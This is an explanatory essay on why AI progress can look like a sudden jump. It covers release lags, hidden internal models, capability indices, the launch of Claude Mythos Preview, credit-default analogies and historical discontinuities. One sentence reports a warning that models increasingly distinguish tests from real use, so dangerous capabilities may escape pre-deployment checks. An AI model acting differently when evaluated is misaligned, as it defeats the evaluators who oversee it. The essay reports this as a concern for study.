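# Apparent jumps in AI progress: technical discontinuities and gaps in what observers can see

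## What counts as a discontinuity, and for whom

AI progress is discontinuous when a new system is far better than the earlier trend implied. Researchers and governments worry about such leaps because they leave less time to prepare than gradual progress does. Most of these observers see only what developers publish, so models that improve a little every week can appear to leap if their developer publishes only twice a year.

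The AI company Anthropic announced its large language model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model, an early version went into widespread use inside the company on 24 February. By the announcement, an engineer there could have worked with changing versions of the model for six weeks and learned where it failed. Some of the early excitement had also faded, because the company had followed up on major research contributions that staff credited to the model and found them real but smaller than people had thought. A newspaper reader got all the news in one day, including the phrase "striking leap" and Anthropic's decision not to put the model on general sale. This reader could not try the model and could compare it only with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

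### The terms

A *discontinuity* is progress far above what the earlier trend implied. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, measures a discontinuity by how early the progress came. If a score that normally climbs one point a month gains ten in a month, it is nine months early. This number depends on which metric one chooses and how one fits a trend to its past values.

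A *technical jump* is a discontinuity in what the best existing system can do, regardless of who knows about it. Outsiders may not know that system exists, so it helps to distinguish two frontiers. The *internal frontier* is the capability of the best model in use inside a developer, released or not. The *public frontier* is the capability of the best model that outsiders can use or have seen measured. *Release lag* is the time between a model's first broad use inside its developer and its public release.

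The public can sometimes see a frontier model's abilities more clearly in some areas than in others. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Someone with access only to Fable 5 could judge fairly well how the underlying model writes essays, but could hardly judge its ability to hack.

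An *apparent discontinuity* is a jump in what an observer sees that does not match a jump in the underlying capability. For example, a laboratory's best models might score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 in successive months, but if it releases only the first and the last, outsiders see a single four-point jump. A patchy historical record can have the same effect. AI Impacts says that two apparently enormous leaps in eighteenth-century cotton ginning "could easily stem from our ignorance of such early developments". The opposite error, which has no common name, is to see smooth progress where there was a technical jump. This can happen when a laboratory makes a real leap but releases it in weakened instalments.

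A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate of progress, as distinct from a single jump. If an index gains one point a month, rises six points in one month, and then goes back to one a month, that is a jump. If it starts gaining two a month and keeps doing so, that is a trend break, even though no single month looks odd. The research group Epoch AI argues for a trend break in several measures of AI capability, which it says began rising faster around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When an unusually good model appears, nobody can be sure whether it marks a jump or a trend break until later models show whether the old pace returns. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty about Mythos Preview, saying that it saw its own trend steepen but did not know whether the steeper trend would last.

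All of these terms except the apparent discontinuity describe the technology. *Surprise* describes the observer. An *information set* is everything a given observer knows at a given time and can use to form expectations, and surprise is the difference between what the observer sees and what that information set led them to expect. For an observer $i$ with information set $I_i$, who sees capability $y_i$,

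$$\text{surprise}_i = y_i - E[\,y_i \mid I_i\,]$$

The subscripts matter because the same model can surprise each observer differently, while whether a technical jump happened doesn't depend on who is observing.

Observers can expect a jump before it happens. The Eiffel Tower is among the largest discontinuities AI Impacts lists for the height of structures, and Parisians watched it go up for two years. The equivalent in AI would be a developer planning a training run far larger than any before it and correctly predicting the result from small trial runs.

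Smooth progress can also surprise people. Suppose the longest task that a model can manage doubles every four months, from one hour in January to eight hours the next January. Someone who tried the model at the start, found it inadequate and came back a year later would be startled, even though progress had stayed exactly on trend, because they probably expected only a modest improvement.

### Who knows what

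The staff on a project are closest to the model and see it while it is still being trained. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model during training, and early indications suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting other staff use it, which it had never done before. Those other staff may know the model's habits well from daily use but know little about the method that produced it.

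Rival laboratories cannot see the model, but their own most advanced internal models are often a good guide to what a competitor might have. Rivals are also the group a developer most wants to keep its methods from. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the result, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

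That study is the clearest case so far of evaluators with special access. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR had eleven weeks, internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly fifteen employees. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. There were therefore at least three levels of access to information: the company's, its evaluators' and the public's. Even with access to the redacted evidence, researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain how to read it, because much of it had more than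 one plausible interpretation.

Some government organisations tested Mythos Preview before its announcement, but most of the world's ministries learned about it from the announcement, as newspapers did. Even a government with test access may see less than it thinks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

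AI forecasters work mostly from public material. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field lacks continuous, real-time insight into what models can do. They judge that monitoring inside the laboratories would show how much AI research AI already does far more reliably than outsiders' guesses from indirect signals.

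The public has the released models, the news, and whatever measurements outside groups publish, which can be late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, covers only public models and should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable ones, according to its own notes. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, a month after the model was announced and ten weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it.

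How surprised these observers are depends on more than how much they know. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A person's information limits what they could reasonably expect without determining what they actually expect.

### Hidden information and ignored information

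An outsider can be surprised because a developer hid information, or because the outsider did not read or did not believe information that was public. People often confuse these two causes, but they call for different remedies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of hiding information from the public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version reported that AI was speeding up the company's own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and drew on it in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Even a careful reader of the public version would have been too sure that the figure was below two, because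 only the private version acknowledged that it might be higher.

Someone who had not followed AI for a year might have been startled by Mythos Preview in April, but much of what startled them was already public. METR, for example, had posted a result for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, four days before Mythos Preview went into internal use. They were catching up on a year of published progress at once and attributed all of it to one model.

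In a hypothetical example, a new model scores 34 on an index. A casual reader expected 20, an outsider who had read everything public expected 28, and researchers on the project, who had seen the model in training, expected 33. Of the casual reader's 14 points of surprise, 8 come from public information the reader ignored, 5 come from information the developer didn't publish, and 1 surprised even the researchers. The developer could remove the 5 points by publishing more, but not the 8.

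The same figures don't show whether there was a technical jump. Suppose the laboratory's best model normally gains a point a month. If last month's best scored 33, there was no jump, and outsiders simply didn't see the earlier steps. If last month's best scored 25, and the researchers had predicted the 33 from trial runs, there was a large jump that hardly surprised them. Distinguishing these cases requires scores for the models in between, which outsiders rarely get. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Epoch AI's review of its hacking skills was able to include an early internal checkpoint as well as the much stronger April version that Anthropic's partners received.

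It is not always clear whether information was hidden from observers or they ignored it. Anthropic's discussion of its own capability trend is public, but it starts on page 41 of a document of well over 200 pages. It seems fair to count that as public for a professional forecaster, but not for a newspaper reader.

### The yardsticks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Benchmark scores make models easy to compare until the best models get nearly everything right, after which the scores no longer show progress.

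Epoch AI's way around that limit is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number. It uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate which benchmarks are harder, and gives more credit for doing well on those. The method comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as examiners do to compare candidates who took different exams.

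Anthropic's version, the *AECI*, adds internal benchmarks that the public cannot see, so its scores are not comparable with the public ECI. It is also less precise for the most capable models. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's capabilities well, so its error bars for the model were wide.

A model's *time horizon*, as METR defines it, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works unattended.

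None of these measures has a true unit. As the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, a person who scores six out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than one who scores four. The ECI's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, much as IQ points do. The time horizon has a similar problem, even though it is measured in hours. When Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 proved much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The scale also has a limited range. In May 2026 METR marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder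 to measure. A jump that appears on only one measure may well come from how that measure works rather than from a change in AI capabilities.

### Takeoff speed and warning shots

Two debates about AI risk lean heavily on whether progress jumps. *Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff need not contain a discontinuity, since a smooth curve can be very steep. What a technical jump would do is remove the systems in between, the ones on which people could test their safety methods and which competitors would also have. For some of the outcomes that people plan for, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the importance of planning depend on how likely a discontinuity is. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

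A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Many people hope for a warning shot because it would supply the evidence while there was still time to use it. The system involved would have to be capable enough to frighten people but not yet able to do irreparable damage, and a large enough technical jump could skip that stage. The people in a position to act would also have to find out about the event.

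## How steady progress can reach observers as a jump

Suppose a developer's models improve at a constant rate, and the public gets each one some months after the staff do. Outsiders then see steady progress unless that delay changes, in which case they see a jump. An observer can use a simple model to calculate how large a jump a change in the delay could produce, and look for another cause if the observed jump is larger than that.

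### Constant and changing lags

Let $C(t)$ be the internal frontier at time $t$, in points on some index, rising at $r$ points a year from a starting value $C_0$. If the release lag is $L$ years, the public frontier $P(t)$ equals what the internal frontier was $L$ years earlier:

$$P(t) = C(t-L) = C_0 + rt - rL$$

The public line has the same slope as the internal one and sits $rL$ points below it. If $r$ is 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the lag $L$ is nine months, outsiders are always 10.5 points behind but still see steady progress of 14 points a year. A constant lag of any length delays the curve without creating a jump. Nobody could tell a nine-month lag from no lag using the public scores alone.

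If the developer shortens the lag by $D$ years, the next release is $D$ years ahead of the public trend and scores $rD$ points more than the trend implied. At 14 points per year, cutting the lag from nine months to three adds $14 \times 0.5 = 7$ points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5.

For example, suppose the staff get a new model every January, and three successive models score 100, 114 and 128. The developer releases each of the first two after nine months, in October, and the third after three months, in April. Outsiders see the first gain of 14 points take twelve months and the second take six, while the staff saw both take twelve. If the lag stays at three months, later releases will also come six months ahead of the old trend, but the slope will be the same.

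A lag that changes gradually alters the apparent rate of progress instead. Differentiating $P(t) = C(t - L(t))$ gives

$$P'(t) = r\,(1 - L'(t))$$

If the lag falls evenly from nine months to three over a year, then $L' = -0.5$ and the public frontier gains 21 points that year. That looks like a trend break, but the faster growth ends when the lag stops falling. If the lag grows evenly from three months to nine over a year, the public frontier gains only 7 points, although progress inside the laboratory has not slowed.

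The delay between building a model and releasing it may well grow. Mills (2026) reports worries among staff at both companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. If a developer holds models back for longer, its progress looks slower to the public, and a later release would reveal more progress at once.

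### How much disclosure alone can explain

At most, a developer can show the public everything it has, which means cutting the lag to zero. Call the lag before the change $L_{\text{old}}$ and the lag after it $L_{\text{new}}$. A release at time $t$ scores $C_0 + r(t - L_{\text{new}})$, while the public trend implied $C_0 + r(t - L_{\text{old}})$. The difference is

$$r\,(L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}) \le r\,L_{\text{old}}$$

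So at a steady internal rate, disclosure alone cannot put a release further ahead of trend than the previous lag. If the lag was nine months, the most that disclosure can produce is a nine-month lead, or 10.5 points. If a release arrives a year ahead of trend, at least three months of that lead need another explanation. (A developer could stretch the bound a little by publishing the score of a model still in training, before its staff have begun to use it.)

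The bound can only rule out disclosure as the full explanation for a jump. A release six months ahead of trend after a nine-month lag might reflect a shorter lag or a technical jump of the same size. To use the bound, outsiders also need a rough idea of the previous lag, which public scores don't provide.

### Releases at intervals

Developers release models at intervals, so the public sees progress in steps. If a developer releases a model every six months with a constant lag, the public frontier stays flat for six months and then rises by 7 points. Observers who only compare each new model with the one before it will keep seeing a leap twice a year, but they could predict the fourth step almost exactly by drawing a line through the first three.

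The improvement over the last model is therefore a poor measure of discontinuity. If the developer in this example also cuts its lag by six months, its next release will gain 14 points. Seven of those are the ordinary step, and only the other seven put the release ahead of trend.

Steps also make lags harder to measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that two developers' models rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst estimating the time between them has to choose which models to match, and that choice affects the estimate. Converting between months and points is rough for similar reasons. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) at three months and about 7 points, but at 14 points a year, three months would be worth only 3.5 points. Epoch AI's later comparison gives four months and 8 points for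 the period since January 2026. Errors of this size matter for the bound, because if the previous lag is wrong by a factor of two, the largest possible disclosure effect will be too.

### Faster progress behind the same lag

The example so far has assumed a constant internal rate of progress. If that rate doubles from 14 to 28 points a year while the lag stays at three months, the gap between the internal and public frontiers grows from 3.5 points to 7. With a release every six months, the improvement at each release grows from 7 points to 14. Both increases occur without the developer becoming more secretive.

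Outsiders also learn of the acceleration late. Suppose the internal rate of progress doubles on 1 January, and the developer releases models on 1 April and 1 October, each three months after its staff began using it. The April model shows where the internal frontier stood on 1 January, so it is on the old trend. The October model shows where the frontier stood on 1 July, and it scores 14 points more than the April model. This release, 7 points above the old trend, is the first public sign of the acceleration, nine months after it began. Disclosure alone cannot explain a gap that large under the bound, because 7 points are six months of progress at the old rate and the lag was only three months.

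Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes the same point about a fixed calendar lag and expects the lag to grow too. Releasing a model takes work that internal use does not: safety classifiers, interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies, legal review, and training for tasks such as making slides. A laboratory racing to improve its models has reason to skip that work, and it may also fear that releases will provoke the government or the public. These are arguments about incentives, and revenue from customers is a reason to release, though Patel expects it to matter less as the race goes on. If progress sped up and the lag also grew, the effects would multiply. With the rate doubled to 28 points a year and the lag doubled to six months, the gap would be 14 points, four times the original 3.5.

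A growing lag can even hide the acceleration completely. If the internal rate doubles to 28 points a year while the lag lengthens by half a month every month, the formula above gives a public rate of $28 \times 0.5 = 14$, the same as before. After a year, the lag has grown from three months to nine, and the gap from 7 points to 21.

There is good evidence that progress has sped up at one developer. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. If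 a three-month lag was originally a gap of 3.5 points, the same lag would be a gap of 4.9 points at 1.4 times the earlier rate and about 10 points at 2.9 times.

The simple model assumes that the internal rate doesn't depend on who has access to the models, which is probably wrong. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux wrote that while only OpenAI had access to its model Astra, productivity rose so much that the company moved some plans forward by about six months. An executive's post about the company's own model is weak evidence, and the plans were for products rather than better models. Still, if unreleased models speed up work on their successors, $r$ rises while outsiders cannot see why.

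### Actors that nobody could measure before

The bound applies to a release measured against the same developer's public trend. An actor whose systems nobody could measure before has no such trend and no previous lag. Its hidden progress includes everything since outsiders could last look, or since the programme began. A laboratory that worked in secret for three years at 14 points a year would reveal 42 points of progress in a day. Outsiders may have guessed its level, but without measurements to correct it, the guess could be wrong by any amount.

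The same gap can exist for a single ability of a familiar model, such as the hacking skills that Claude Fable 5's safeguards hide. Outsiders who know they are nine months behind on the model's writing can't infer from that how far behind they are on its hacking.

### Foreseeable to managers, sudden for the market

Economists have worked out an exact version of this idea for companies that default on their debts. In this version, a company's assets lose value gradually, and its managers shut it down when the value falls to a certain threshold. The managers always know what the assets are worth, so they can see the threshold approaching. The bondholders get only occasional, imprecise accounting reports, so for all they know, the company may already be just above the threshold. Default could come at any moment, and it is sudden for them even though the assets lost value gradually.

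Duffie and Lando (2001), in *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information*, proved this for a company whose asset value $V_t$ moves randomly but without jumps. Default happens at the time $\tau$ when $V_t$ first falls to the threshold $V_B$. Write $\mathcal{F}_t$ for what the informed owners, who run the company, know at time $t$, and $\mathcal{H}_t$ for what the bond market knows. As long as the company survives,

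$$\lim_{h \to 0} \frac{P(\tau \le t+h \mid \mathcal{F}_t)}{h} = 0, \qquad \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{P(\tau \le t+h \mid \mathcal{H}_t)}{h} = \lambda_t > 0$$

For both groups, the chance of default in the next $h$ years shrinks as $h$ does. It shrinks faster than $h$ for the owners, because they know that the assets still have some distance to fall, but only in proportion to $h$ for the market. The market therefore faces default at a rate $\lambda_t$, called the *default intensity*.

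The market's uncertainty determines the rate. Let $f$ be the probability density that the market assigns to the logarithm of the asset value, and $\sigma$ the volatility of the assets. Then

$$\lambda_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2 f'(\log V_B)$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the density just above the threshold. In a short time $h$ the assets typically move by about $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, so only a company within that distance can default. The density is zero at the threshold and rises from there, which makes the probability of being that close about $f'\sigma^2 h$. Roughly half of the moves go down, and dividing by $h$ leaves the formula. If the market knew the asset value exactly, it would assign no probability to the region next to the threshold, and the rate would be zero.

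In the theory's terms, default is *predictable* for the owners because they can observe a series of earlier moments that close in on it, such as when the assets first come within 10, then 1, then 0.1 of the threshold. For the market it is *totally inaccessible*, meaning that any series of moments the market can recognise as they happen has zero probability of closing in on the default from before it. Jarrow and Protter (2004), in *Structural versus Reduced-Form Models*, used this difference to reconcile two families of credit models that seemed to disagree about default. Models that assume the manager's information usually give a predictable default time, while those that assume the market's information usually give an inaccessible one.

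Less accurate reports can also raise the estimated chance of default. In Duffie and Lando's numerical example, the default threshold is 78, and the company reported assets of 86.3 both a year ago and today. The chance of default within a year is about 2.9% if today's report is exact and about 6.7% if such reports typically err by 10%.

Investors can be surprised even when reports are accurate, if they see less than managers do. In the mathematical model in *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* (Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues, 2004), managers watch a cash balance that moves continuously, while investors mostly see only whether it is above or below zero. The longer the balance stays below zero, the lower investors' best estimate of it falls. When the balance rises back through zero, their estimate jumps to zero at once, which creates an apparent discontinuity even though the balance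 itself moved smoothly.

*Credit Spreads and Incomplete Information* (Lindset, Lund and Persson, 2008) is the closest match to the lag model. In it, investors see a company's earnings accurately but late, so an investor with a delay of $k$ values the company at time $t$ exactly as a fully informed one did at $t-k$. A delay shared by everyone makes little difference to the price of the company's debt. But if the owners learn the earnings sooner than the bondholders, the bondholders demand extra interest even on very short loans, because the company may be about to default without their knowing.

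This is consistent with the finding that a constant lag creates no jump, because the bondholders' lag is not constant. They see the earnings late but learn of a default immediately. An AI incident or a sudden announcement can likewise reveal a crucial fact without the usual delay, even if the developer's release lag is otherwise constant.

The theorem has limits. It concerns the timing of an event, and a company's assets are far better defined than AI capability. *Dynamic Defaultable Term Structure Modelling beyond the Intensity Paradigm* (2014) also shows that the result fails when default can happen on dates known in advance, such as the day a debt is due. Investors know to watch that day, however little they know about the company. Likewise, if a developer announces a release date, the model's score may still surprise observers, but the date won't.

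A sudden default doesn't prove that the assets moved smoothly, either. Duffie and Lando note that lenders can also charge extra for short loans in a model where assets are perfectly visible but sometimes jump. The market's reaction alone therefore doesn't show whether the company's assets jumped or moved smoothly while lenders saw them imperfectly. AI observers have the same problem when they see a surprising benchmark score.

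### Telling the cases apart

Four tests help to find out why a release is far above trend. An observer can ask whether insiders were surprised, whether dating models by internal use removes the jump, whether the jump appears on several measures, and whether later models stay above the old trend. The last three give different patterns for different causes:

| Cause of the high score | Models dated by internal use | Other measures | Later models |
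|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter release lag | Back on the old trend | Also high | Parallel to the old trend while the lag stays short |
| One-off technical jump | Still high | Also high if the gain is general | Parallel to the old trend |
| Faster internal progress | Still high | Also high if the gain is general | Further and further above the old trend |
| Fault in one measure | Still high | Normal | Depends on the fault |

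*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, puts the scores on Anthropic's AECI chart at about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and about 161 for Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. At the earlier pace of nearly 16 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken six months instead of two.

If the people who had used the unreleased models expected the score, outsiders were surprised because they lacked information. But insiders can foresee a technical jump, so their lack of surprise does not prove that progress was smooth. Their accounts are also hard to check. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. That suggests a real advance, but the company admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate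 publicly. Redactions make METR's study hard for outsiders to check too.

Plotting each model by the date staff began using it, instead of its release date, seems unlikely to remove the jump at Mythos Preview. If a shorter lag between internal use and release caused the jump, this correction would put the points on a straight line. But an early version of Mythos Preview went into wide internal use on 24 February, less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, so the correction makes the jump steeper unless Opus 4.6 also moves back a long way. The jump would disappear only if Anthropic's staff had been using Opus 4.6 since about late August 2025, more than five months before its release.

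This test can mislead when a model improves between its first internal use and its release. The score of 161 is for the version announced in April, and assigning it to an early version from February exaggerates the jump. Analysts also have to decide what counts as internal use. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to calculate an average internal lead of about 5 AECI points. That chart uses the date when most Anthropic employees could use each model, but a small research team may have had it well before then.

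A jump that appears on only one index may reflect the benchmarks chosen for that index. Anthropic, for example, may have worked hardest on the internal benchmarks that only its own index includes. Agreement between several measures makes this explanation less likely, but it cannot separate a technical jump from a shorter lag before release, since a model released early is ahead on every measure. Checking several measures can also lead observers to dismiss a real jump in one narrow ability, or to miss a general one because the other benchmarks were already too easy to show it.

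Measures from outside the laboratory can also mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in the part of 2026 it covers. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

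The best test for a trend break is whether later models stay above the old trend. This test can't distinguish a shorter lag from a one-off technical jump, because both leave later models on a higher, parallel line. A single later model back on the old trend also doesn't show that the jump was false. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was on the old trend. However, leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, and releasing a smaller model alongside it doesn't lower the frontier.

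With so few models, the estimated speed-up depended heavily on which model was taken as the start of the faster trend. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.86 times if the trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. In November, seven months after the announcement, METR published an estimate of roughly double the old pace, which is close to Anthropic's lower figure and suggests a lasting acceleration instead.

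## What the search for historical discontinuities found

Nobody can be sure how to interpret a jump in AI until later models arrive, but for older technologies the later record already exists. In a project for AI Impacts between 2015 and 2021, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo searched that record for moments when a technology jumped far ahead of its own trend. They wanted to know how common such jumps are and where they tend to occur.

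### How the researchers measured a jump

The team collected about ninety suggestions. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt rises, and a public bounty. The bounty offered $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The researchers then looked for a metric with a usable historical record. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

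For each new data point, they worked out how long the old rate of progress would have taken to produce the same gain, and subtracted the time that had actually passed. If the metric rose from $y_0$ at time $t_0$ to $y_1$ at time $t_1$, and had been growing by $r$ a year, the discontinuity in years is

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

In their example, a technology was at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a trend grows by a constant percentage instead, the same calculation applies to the logarithm of the metric.

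Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has no discontinuity.

The researchers recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. Some of these were unremarkable because the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to fit a trend with confidence. One researcher therefore judged, without a statistical test, whether each point clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called those that did *robust*.

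### The results

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years. There were 88 in all, and 39 of them were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can put several metrics ahead at once. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through the ten:

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
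| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
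| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. Most trends had no such jumps, but in the 12 that did, the average was 38%. The chance of such a jump in a given trend was about 0.1% per year.

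Neither of the two AI trends had a ten-year jump. One was the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs label pictures. Every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011, but in 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* counts this as three years of progress if one extrapolates the error rate in a straight line, four if one extrapolates its logarithm, and six if one extrapolates its reciprocal. The contest had run only twice before, which is too little data to tell which method is right.

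The other AI trend was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. It was so regular that a jump in 2008 to four years ahead of the trend stands out. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes part of the jump to faster computers, which the Swedish association that ran the ratings began using at about the time a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared. Ratings also rose sharply on other lists that kept the same hardware, so part of the jump was real.

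### What people knew at the time

The size of a jump in years does not show how much it surprised people. The second transatlantic telegraph, in 1866, was 1,335 years ahead of trend, but people had known since 1858 that a cable could carry messages across the ocean. The first cable worked for about a month that year, and people celebrated in the streets. Its backers then struggled to raise money for another and lost a cable at sea in 1865, but newspaper readers still had good reason to expect a working cable eventually.

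People could also have foreseen the jump in speed from intercontinental missiles. The Soviet R-7 flew successfully in August 1957. The fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across the Atlantic averaged 288 knots, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots. That estimate is uncertain, but any missile fast enough to cross the ocean would have been more than a century ahead of the trend.

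A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must be moving very fast to go far. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile that leaves the ground at 45 degrees and lands a distance $R$ away has a horizontal speed of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, Grace puts this at about 7,000 knots. A slower missile falls into the sea and does not enter the record at all. Rockets could therefore improve gradually for years without affecting the metric, and then beat every aeroplane by a factor of more than twenty as soon as they had the range. An observer who knew that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes could have predicted this, though Soviet secrecy made the rockets hard to follow.

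Aeroplanes had passed the same kind of threshold in 1919. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ocean liners. But planes got faster for sixteen years before one had the range for a non-stop crossing, and that one flew about four times as fast as the best liner. People who followed crossing times saw 351 years of progress in that one flight, though anyone following aviation had already seen planes improve over many years.

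The way the researchers dated their evidence may explain the two enormous leaps in cotton ginning, in 1747 and 1788. They plotted the best performance they could find evidence for at each date, so if they knew only that an improvement had come between 2010 and 2015, they put it in 2015. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* uses the dates on which somebody reported how much a gin could process, because invention dates are hard to find. Any gradual improvement between two reports therefore appears as a single jump at the date of the later one.

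Slow trends exaggerate the effect. In the surviving records, output per worker for cotton gins grew by only about 0.05% a year before 1747. At that rate it takes nearly 1,400 years to double, so a single unrecorded doubling is enough to create a thousand-year discontinuity.

Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 is much more famous than either of these, but AI Impacts estimates that it was only 10 to 25 years ahead. American cotton production was already growing about as fast before Whitney's invention as after it, although the popular story credits his gin with the growth. Some planters still used the older foot gin sixty years later.

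Nuclear weapons were a real jump in explosive power, and they were developed in secret. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT by weight to about twice. The 1945 bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and at more than 3,000 years under other reasonable readings of the earlier trend.

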